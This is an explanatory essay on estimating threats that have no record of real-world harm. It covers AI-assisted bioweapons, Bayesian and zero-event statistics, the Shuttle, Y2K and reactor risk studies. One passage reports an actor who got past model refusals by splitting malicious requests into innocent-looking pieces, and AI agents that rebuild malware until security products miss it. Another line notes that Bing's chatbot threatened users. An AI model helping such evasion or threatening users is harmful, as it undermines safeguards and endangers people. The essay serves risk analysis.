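# Reasoning about threats whose real-world impact has no track record yet

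## What it means for a threat to have no track record

A threat has no track record when nobody has seen its technique in real use often enough to estimate how frequently it does harm. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires because they have decades of claims from a great many houses and the rate is fairly steady, but nobody has such a record for attacks with engineered viruses. Governments and companies still have to decide whether to spend money or impose restrictions because of such threats. They use laboratory tests, mathematical models, comparisons with past scares and expert judgement in place of a damage count. How far to trust these substitutes is a question in statistics and intelligence analysis, and in the older debate over precaution in health and environmental policy.

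Help from artificial intelligence (AI) in building a pathogen is a useful first case because the test results are strong and there is no known attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, cite a study in which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The worry now extends to trained scientists. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, no longer gives that assurance for its current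 models. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's chemical and biological assessments, notes that the company already treats several models as able to significantly help people with only basic technical training make and deploy known weapons, though this safety classification does not mean that anyone has done so.

As far as the public knows, nobody has used AI to carry out a biological attack. According to the New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, past examples of biological misuse of AI have generally come from research settings rather than the real world. Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite also stress that an attacker still has to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures, which a written test leaves out.

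### Four states of a technique

Calling the AI-assisted pathogen "real" or "hypothetical" doesn't get far, since a technique can be in any of four states.

A threat may have been only *described*, meaning that someone has set out how it would work. One example is scenarios in which humans permanently lose control of AI systems. Bengio and colleagues call these scenarios hypothesised, and judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities.

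A technique is *demonstrated* once it has worked in a laboratory, a test or an exercise. Researchers have used a biological foundation model (an AI model trained on biological data) to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first AI design on the scale of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people, so they have clearly demonstrated something closely related to the feared weapon, but not the weapon itself.

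A technique has been *tried in the field* when people with purposes of their own have used it outside the laboratory, but too few times to yield a rate. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports what former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told the researcher Antonia Jülich. They said one faction had used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches, and that eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. In Yemen, Anthropic found a cell that wrote guidance software with Claude and test-fired a guided rocket. The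 test apparently failed, and within hours the cell asked Claude why. Although a test launch is not an attack, this one differs from a researcher's exercise because the cell meant to field the weapon.

Finally, a technique may be in *use at scale*, as AI-assisted fraud and computer intrusion already are. Anthropic describes a case in which a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customer organisations, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. A track record becomes possible only in this state, and only if someone counts the incidents. Bengio and colleagues report that scams and blackmail with AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

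Pathogen-building spans more than one of the four categories because it is a chain of steps. AI help with troubleshooting a protocol has been demonstrated, but AI help with the whole chain, from first idea to release, has only been described. Anthropic also presents five cases that might count as field trials, in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. In one, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt avian influenza to mammals. The company does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, but Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times that the cases were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work. The public evidence doesn't establish which description is right, so for now the cautious label for the AI-assisted bioweapon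 is "demonstrated in part".

### Threats and hazards

A threat has an adversary behind it, unlike the hazards that accident engineers study, such as a weak dam or a leaking valve, which can cause harm without anyone intending it. The adversary needs intent, capability and opportunity. European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024) names intent and capability as the factors that intelligence agencies mainly consider. Opportunity covers access to materials and to a target. If any one of the three is missing, there is no threat. A score on a virology test is evidence about only part of capability, and not about intent or opportunity.

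The European Leadership Network also says that terrorist groups have wanted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but have so far failed to create them. This is slightly overstated, since the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The claim is more accurate for biological weapons that could start an epidemic.

The same piece of work can be both a hazard and a threat. The avian influenza experiments could have led to a laboratory accident, or they could have produced knowledge for somebody who wanted an outbreak. Past frequencies are a much better guide to accidents than to deliberate attacks, because adversaries adapt to precautions, while metal fatigue develops the same way when an airline changes its inspections.

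Makers of security software used to slow down spies by identifying their malware and blocking it, which forced the spies to build new tools. Anthropic reports that a Russian espionage operation now uses AI agents to watch whether security products detect its malware, and to modify and rebuild the program until they don't. A detection rate that a defender measured last month therefore describes only last month's malware. Anthropic also describes a smaller example, in which Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an actor in Iran. The safeguards worked less consistently once the actor broke the job into small, innocent-looking pieces, so that refusal rate was accurate only for the actor's earlier approach.

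Past figures can also overstate a threat because attackers adapt. An attacker with a cheap, familiar method may never use the frightening new one. Jülich found that Boko Haram's use of AI remains conventional, although some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons.

Adversaries also hide what they are doing. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic infers that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. If so, the cases that come to light will disproportionately involve unsophisticated actors.

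### The two opposed arguments

The *no-evidence objection* is the argument that a threat deserves discounting because nobody has recorded real-world harm from it. Its supporters reason that people can imagine any number of catastrophes but money and official attention are limited, and that observed harm is the best way to tell real threats from imagined ones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject probability estimates for the risk from human-level AI because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". Supporters of the objection also argue that laboratory success can't replace observed harm, since real attacks need materials and practical skill that no test includes. Nor do they think a new tool's potential for harm is enough if older tools could do the same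 harm. The investor Martin Casado, whom the paper also quotes, wants regulators to wait until they understand the *marginal risk*, meaning the risk that a new technique adds to what existing tools already allow. Supporters add that restrictions are certain to burden vaccine research and defensive work from the first day, and that bad rules tend to stay. They also object that if people respond to each year without harm by saying "not yet", no observation could count against the warning.

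The *precautionary principle* is the common name for a family of rules that permit or require protection before science has established a harm. The argument for precaution is that when a harm is unprecedented, the evidence an objector is waiting for is the harm itself, so waiting means acting only after the first disaster. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that this record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Waiting to learn from damage is reasonable when the damage is limited and repairable, but nobody can undo an engineered epidemic, and vaccines and disease surveillance must be started long before they are needed. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, therefore calls for layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons capabilities become "undeniably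 advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective", and Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, demands clear triggers for action ahead of a crisis. Evidence may also be missing for reasons other than safety, since weapons treaties and national security law make the most informative experiments hard to run or publish. Industries under threat of regulation also have strong reasons to keep asking for more proof, as tobacco and fossil fuel interests did. When rising scores on its own tests prompted Anthropic to put stricter protections on its model Claude Opus 4, it called the step "a precautionary decision".

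Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late the "evidence dilemma".

### Two ways of being wrong

Each argument mainly guards against one kind of mistake. A *false alarm* is a warning about a harm that was not real, or an action people take on such a warning. A *missed warning* is a real harm that somebody warned about but nobody acted on.

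| | The harm is real | The harm is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **People act on the warning** | No error: for example, checks on DNA orders stop an attacker | **False alarm**: laboratories bear cost and delay to prevent an attack that nobody could have carried out |
| **People do not act** | **Missed warning**: the attack comes, and the defences are not there | No error in the decision, though the warning itself was a false alarm |

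Decision-makers have to choose whether to act on a warning without knowing whether the threat is real, and they may not find out afterward. If a government tightens the checks on DNA orders and no attack follows, the checks may have deterred somebody, or there may never have been anybody to deter. If it ignores a warning about a real threat, that decision looks sensible until the day of the attack.

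### Terms for thin evidence

A *reference class is* the set of past cases that somebody chooses to compare with the present one. For an AI-assisted biological attack, it might be every terrorist attempt at a biological weapon or every laboratory technique that once alarmed people. The *base rate* is how often the event happened within that set. If two out of forty attempts had caused deaths (the figures are invented), the base rate would be 5%. Somebody who picks the other set will get a different rate, even if they know nothing more about AI.

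*Likelihood* is how probable an analyst thinks an event is. *Confidence* is how good the analyst thinks the basis for that judgement is, and careful analysts state it separately. An analyst might call an AI-assisted attack within the year very unlikely, but with low confidence, because the judgement rests on a few laboratory tests and some company reports. The analyst might give a rare kind of plane crash the same likelihood with high confidence, because that judgement rests on decades of flights.

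*Exposure* is the number of real opportunities in which the harm could have happened and somebody would have noticed. Challenger had an exposure of nine flights before its last launch. For the AI-assisted pathogen, exposure is the number of people with the intent, a laboratory and a capable model who have tried, and there is no public count of them. Five quiet years would suggest that the attack is hard if hundreds of groups had tried and failed, but not if none had tried.

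### Which evidence answers which question

People on both sides of the argument tend to use one kind of evidence to answer a question that suits another kind, for example by treating a test score as a forecast of attacks.

| Kind of evidence | The question it suits |
|---|---|
| Absence of incidents | How far should a quiet period lower the estimate, given the exposure behind it? |
| Probability theory and risk models | What range of probabilities is defensible for an event that nobody has observed? |
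| Record of past warnings | How often did earlier alarms about a technology prove true? |
| Intelligence practice | How should an analyst state a judgement when the sources are few or poor? |
| Forecasting tournaments | How accurate are people's probabilities when the event has no precedent? |
| Experiments, such as the trials of AI help in biology laboratories | How much *uplift* does a tool give, meaning the gain over what people could do with existing resources? |
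| First field observations | Do real adversaries use the technique, and what do they get out of it? |

Only experiments and field observations add new facts about the technique itself. The other rows cover how to reason from existing facts, which are all we have for a technique that is still only described. Even perfect answers to all seven questions would not settle whether to act, because that also depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed warning would each do.

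## What the absence of incidents can and cannot show

A period without incidents is evidence against a threat only to the extent that the threat, if real, would have caused an incident by now and someone would have noticed. A silent night is reassuring on a street where every house has a smoke alarm, but means very little if no house has one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, quantifies this.

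### How far silence should move an estimate

Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% probability that a technique is usable at scale. This starting figure is the *prior*. Let d be the chance that a usable technique would have produced a visible incident by now. Silence can then come about in two ways. Either the technique is usable and no incident has surfaced, which has probability 0.30 × (1 − d), or it is unusable, which has probability 0.70. The revised probability is the usable share of the total:

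P(usable, given silence) = 0.30 × (1 − d) / [0.30 × (1 − d) + 0.70]

If d is 20%, this comes to 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%. If d is 90%, it comes to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%.

| Chance that a usable technique would have caused a visible incident by now | Probability that it is usable, after silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

Two analysts can start with the same prior, look at the same empty record and still arrive at 26% and 4%, because they disagree about d, the probability that an incident would be on record by now if the threat were real. Arguments about whether the lack of incidents is reassuring are therefore mostly about d, which depends on how many people have tried, how often an attempt would succeed and how likely outsiders would be to notice. The objection that there is no evidence of a threat is strong only when d is high. The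 usual reply, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is strictly true only when d is zero.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives an example in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Sarah fishes in a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide, and she catches only fish longer than six inches. She has learned almost nothing about small fish, because the net couldn't have caught them, and fishing for another week with the same net won't help. Similarly, another year without a known incident lowers the estimate only if that year included attempts that could have come to light.

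### Estimating a rate from zero events

The discussion so far has treated the technique as either usable or not. Often people want to know how frequently attempts cause harm, and statisticians have simple formulas for cases where no harm has been recorded yet. Surgeons need these formulas too. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) is a reminder to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications at all.

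The *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not been observed. If the event has probability p in each of n independent trials (the exposure), the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. For 60 trials, it is about 5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, describes a hospital that puts 100 low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors, and nothing goes wrong in six months. By the rule, the risk per patient could still be as high as 3%.

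People call 3/n a "95% upper bound", which is easy to misread. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, explains that 95% confidence in a bound means there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures if the true failure rate were above the bound. An analyst also needs a prior to say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

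Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century prior treats every value of p, the probability of the event in each trial, as equally likely between 0 and 1. After n trials without the event, the average of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2), a result known as the *rule of succession*. For 60 trials it is 1/62, or 1.6%. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight near 0 and 1. It adds half an event and half a non-event, so the formula in Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* becomes 0.5/(n + 1) when the event has never happened. For 60 trials that is 0.8%.

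| Method | What it gives | 60 trials, no events | No trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record | 5% | No limit below 100% |
| Laplace | An average estimate, from a flat prior | 1.6% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | An average estimate, from a prior weighted toward the extremes | 0.8% | 50% |

The 5% and 1.6% figures differ mostly because the first is a limit and the second is an average. A 95% limit calculated from Laplace's prior is 4.8%, almost the same as the rule of three gives. The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates differ only because their priors do, and Laplace's stays about twice as high however long the period without incidents.

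Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that nobody should call such an analysis objective. Both priors also put half their weight on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most real risks. In their example, an old X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. With a prior centred on the old agent, the average estimate is 0.022% and the upper limit is 0.11%.

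Choosing the high figure to be safe can also backfire. For example, assuming a high false-positive rate makes illness look less likely after a positive test. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using the average from a prior that the three researchers built on medical advice.

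Some sceptics suspect that an event cannot happen, but none of these methods lets the analyst conclude that. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a fix that the biologist Haldane proposed in 1932, which gives "this never happens" its own prior probability. If that probability is one half, the chance of the event on the next trial falls to 1/(n + 2)² after n trials without it. After 60 such trials, the chance is about 0.03%, compared with 1.6% under Laplace's rule. Engineers get a similar effect in software testing. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), failure-free running can support confidence over an indefinitely long future if there is some chance that the program has no faults, but a single failure reduces that long-run confidence to zero.

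The apparent support that Haldane's rule gives the no-evidence objection depends heavily on what he assumed about how often the event would occur if it were possible. He treated a rate of 90% as no less likely than a rate of 1%, and a record without incidents quickly rules out the high rates. If a usable technique instead succeeded in only 1% of attempts, there would be a 55% chance of seeing no successes in sixty attempts, and the analyst's original 30% estimate would fall only to 19%.

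### When nobody has tried

If nobody has attempted the harm, the record contains no information about whether the technique works. Because n is zero, the rule of three sets no limit, and Laplace and Jeffreys both give 50%, the midpoint of their priors. In the Bayesian example, d is zero and the estimate stays at 30%.

One problem with counting years instead of attempts is that the estimate can depend on how the time is divided into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists who have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. Both use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the past decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21. Sevilla and Erdil instead calculate the chance as 1/(1 + t/T), where T is the length of the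 quiet record and t is the period ahead. This formula gives the same answer in any unit of time.

The formula uses calendar time, which doesn't measure exposure. After three years without an incident involving a new technology, it puts the chance of one in the fourth year at 25%, whether thousands of people have been trying to cause one or nobody has. That figure comes mostly from an imaginary event built into the formula. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

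### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

NASA had flown the Space Shuttle 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Casper and colleagues count only the nine flights of the orbiter Challenger, but the whole fleet used the type of booster joint that failed, so 24 is the better figure for exposure. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one Shuttle.

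The 24 flights were weak evidence for choosing between these estimates. A clean run of that length was almost certain if the managers were right, but it still had a 79% chance if the engineers were. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' figure. An exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of losing a flight, while Laplace's estimate is 3.8% and Jeffreys's is 2%. NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss for the rule of three to give an upper bound of 1 in 100,000.

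The engineers' side had more evidence than the count of losses. A range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Earlier Shuttle flights had also given warning, because hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case a third of the way through the ring's radius. Officials noted that a ring failed in a test only when cut three times as deep, and claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that nobody fully understood the joint.

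Counting only disasters leaves out such evidence. For a deliberate threat, the equivalent evidence is foiled plots and failed tests, such as the Yemeni cell's rocket launch.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011. The chance of two or more losses was 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was. The flights weren't identical trials, since NASA redesigned the booster joints after 1986 and lost Columbia to a different fault in 2003, but no sensible adjustment for these differences would make the managers' estimate plausible.

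### Why the formulas fail for deliberate threats

The formulas assume that trials are alike and independent, and that somebody would notice a harmful result. Those assumptions were doubtful for the Shuttle and are even more doubtful for threats that involve an adversary.

Past failures are weaker evidence about current risk if AI models have since become more capable. Suppose 60 groups have tried to build a weapon with AI help and failed, but only five of them had a current model. Sixty comparable failures would put the upper bound on the success rate at 5%, but five would put it at 45%. Anthropic no longer gives the assurance about dangerous biology that it gave for its 2025 models, so the absence of incidents in 2025 is weak evidence about today's risk. Rates can also fall over time. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the Shuttle's main engines. Thirteen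 came in the first half, and fewer came later because engineers were finding and fixing the faults.

Attempts may also fail for a shared reason. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor has to use other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations for a run of successful tests before relying on it. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993 without causing any known illness, because it was using a harmless vaccine strain. After the first failure, repeating the spraying added almost no evidence about what a group with a virulent strain could do.

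Some incidents go unnoticed or unreported. If outsiders would recognise only one successful attack in five, then 60 trials with no observed success are compatible with a success rate as high as about 25%, rather than 5%. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee sect contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed food handlers, and it emerged only the following year that the contamination was deliberate. Companies may also keep quiet about incidents they notice. Casper and colleagues recall that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

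*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a cautious way to assess self-driving software from unreliable records. An assessor who knows that two failures happened, but not which of two kinds they were, calculates the confidence for all three possible combinations and keeps the lowest. This is sensible when there are so few unknowns. For a covert threat, the possible records might include many successes that nobody saw, and the lowest figure could be close to zero.

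Attackers may also be able to use a technique but have an easier option. A burglar who finds the back door open doesn't pick the lock, so a year without picked locks is little evidence of how good the locks are. This is one possible explanation for the lack of incidents after new AI hacking models appeared, since stolen passwords still work. Attacks can also start abruptly without any advance in the technique, if the easier option is closed off. When banks put chips in payment cards, counterfeiting became harder and more fraud moved online, where criminals needed only the card number.

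### Defences and the year-2000 problem

An absence of serious incidents can mean either that precautions worked or that the threat was exaggerated. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and programmers warned that these programs would read 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900. Governments and companies spent, by common estimates, several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Only scattered, mostly minor faults occurred that day, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated.

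The quiet January of 2000 can't by itself show whether the Y2K repairs were needed. It was very likely if the danger was real and the repairs worked, and just as likely if there had never been much danger. Sceptics therefore point to Italy, Russia, South Korea and many small businesses, which spent comparatively little on preparation, yet few of them had serious trouble. This is better evidence, because a real danger should have caused failures where nobody had removed it. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries relied less on old computer systems and received software that manufacturers had already corrected. They also point to the faults that programmers found when they set test systems' clocks forward, which are evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the quiet.

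Those tests leave little doubt that the fault was real and that many large systems needed the work. The lack of major disruption in less prepared countries still counts against the most catastrophic predictions and suggests that some of the spending achieved very little. For AI misuse, the nearest equivalent to Italy would be capable models without safeguards. An absence of incidents involving those models would be more informative, provided that people with harmful aims were using them.

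### Catastrophes that leave no observers

The detection problem is extreme for events that would kill everyone, because no survivor could ever find one in the historical record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that past frequencies therefore make such risks look too small. In its example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Only one in eleven of the histories that still contain people includes an eruption, so survivors who take that as the true rate will underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and the paper concludes that historical estimates deserve no confidence for events certain to wipe us out.

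Thomas replies that this calculation runs in the wrong direction, because it starts from a known risk and works out what survivors would see. Real people know the record and have to infer the risk. Their long survival is also evidence about that risk. Humanity would survive twenty periods about six times in a million if the chance of an eruption in each period were 50%, but about 18% of the time if it were one in eleven. When an analyst counts both the survival and the observed eruptions, the two effects cancel and the best estimate is close to the observed rate.

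To test the point, Thomas imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever eruptions had occurred. She could have discovered an eruption that wiped out humanity, and Jack on Earth could not, but both know the same facts about what happened, so they should reach the same estimate. Some philosophers would dispute the assumption that learning "I am Jack" rather than "I am Jill" gives no further information about eruptions. The argument is still convincing for the volcano example, because it uses all the evidence that Jack has. The dispute matters little for most threats from new technology, since even a terrible epidemic would normally leave survivors to record it.

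## Estimating events that have never been observed

Analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened by breaking it into steps that have happened. In the early 1970s no commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, but plenty of pumps and valves had failed, so engineers could estimate how often such failures would combine to cause one. The estimate depends on the probability assigned to each step, how the steps affect one another, and whether the analyst has thought of every route to the disaster.

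### Multiplying the steps

A *fault tree* starts with the disaster and works backward through everything that could cause it. An *event tree* starts with a single failure and works forward to its possible consequences. If a disaster needs two independent faults, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either fault is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. An *attack chain* applies the same arithmetic to an adversary who must complete a series of steps.

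Suppose, using invented figures, that a group planning a biological attack has a 30% chance of obtaining a dangerous pathogen. If it succeeds, it has a 20% chance of growing enough, then a 10% chance of making a usable weapon, and then a 20% chance of releasing it before the police step in. The chance of completing all four steps is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0012, or 0.12%.

Moderate errors in these figures compound quickly. If each is three times too low, the true product is 3⁴ = 81 times higher, at 9.7%, and it is 81 times lower if each is three times too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so four unrelated errors of this size would typically make the product wrong by a factor of about nine. An analyst can't count on errors cancelling, because the same team often supplies all the figures and may be too pessimistic or too optimistic throughout.

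Multiplying the steps' average success rates also gives the wrong answer when the steps are linked. Suppose the averages across all groups are the four figures above, but one group in ten is expert and would have a 90%, 80%, 70% and 80% chance of completing the respective steps. A group picked at random then has a 4.0% chance of completing all four, more than thirty times the simple product, because a group that completes the first step is more likely to be expert. Links between steps can also lower the overall probability. For example, recruiting more specialists makes a weapon easier to build but also makes the plot easier to detect.

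### The reactor study of 1975

Regulators relied on expert opinion before anyone had done this arithmetic for a whole nuclear reactor. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, put the probability at about one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody knew the real figure.

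In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). A team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen analysed two reactors in detail, one of each main American type, and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000). There was too little operating experience to check this estimate. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt, which by the rule of three gives only an upper limit of 1 in 100 per reactor per year.

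Critics attacked the calculations so vigorously that the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain, however, that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty by putting it at a factor of five, though they declined to offer a better figure. The team's errors did not all point the same way. For example, it had dealt badly with failures that share a cause, which suggested a higher risk, but had also given no credit for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which suggested a lower one.

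The committee's most striking example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the chance of losing all three is 10⁻¹². If one in a hundred of those failures has a cause that disables all three rods, the chance is 10⁻⁶. Rasmussen's team treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind", and advised analysts with so little data to state bounds instead of a single number.

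Shared causes were also a problem in practice. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

The committee still thought the method was sound, although one member doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that a core melt was very unlikely. The committee also criticised the NRC for neglecting one of WASH-1400's main findings, that small coolant leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk. About six months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and about half the core melted. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the agency had nearly abandoned the method after the Lewis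 review, but took it up again after the accident because WASH-1400 had anticipated both the small leak and the operator error.

Some people in the nuclear industry thought the 1975 estimate was too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the estimate was most likely twelve times too high. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) concluded from the operating record at the time that the estimate could not be too low.

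Two more accidents have since melted the cores of power reactors, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. How accurate the estimate has been depends on which reactors one counts. The running times below are approximate.

| Reactors counted | Core-melt accidents | Reactor-years | Accidents expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
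| Light-water reactors, the kind Rasmussen's team studied | 2 | 16,000 | 0.8 | 19% |
| US reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |

In each row, accidents have been 2.5 to 4 times as frequent as the estimate implied, but there have been so few that chance could explain the difference. For all power reactors, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300, which includes Rasmussen's figure. The industry's lower estimate is harder to reconcile with the record. If the risk were twelve times smaller than 1 in 20,000, the chance of two or more light-water accidents would have been only about 0.2%.

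These comparisons also depend on what counts as an accident. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, and counting them separately would raise the world total to five, which had a 0.4% chance at Rasmussen's rate. But a single tsunami disabled the power supplies, so the three meltdowns were closer to one event than to three. Chernobyl was a Soviet design very different from the two reactors in WASH-1400, and only part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. Operators and regulators made changes after each accident, so the reactor-years are not repeated trials of the same machine.

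Fukushima supports the Lewis committee's doubts about WASH-1400's treatment of earthquakes as a negligible part of the total risk. The record suggests that the report's overall estimate was roughly the right size and, if too low, probably by less than a factor of ten. That is a respectable result, but Rasmussen's team had failure data for many components and did not face an adversary looking for failure paths they had missed.

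### Missing branches and persuasive stories

People are bad at noticing what a fault tree leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, Slovic and two co-authors asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to divide the failures among the causes in a fault tree diagram. The full version had six named causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a category for all other problems. Other students saw a version without three of the named causes. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the whole share of the missing causes into "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

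| Who saw the shortened diagram | Causes removed | Share that belonged in "all other problems" | Share they put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The "correct" shares come from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, so the experiment shows that the estimates were inconsistent but not which were right. The inconsistency is still large, and the mechanics' experience only partly protected them from it. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. A later experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), traced the effect mainly to what comes easily to mind, and partly to unclear categories.

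How finely a tree divides its branches can also affect people's judgments. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978; reprinted 2012) reports that splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. A model with ten branches for one kind of attack and a single branch for everything else could therefore make that kind of attack look too likely.

Experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven prominent engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven contained it. The understated error bounds that the Lewis committee criticized are thus a common failing.

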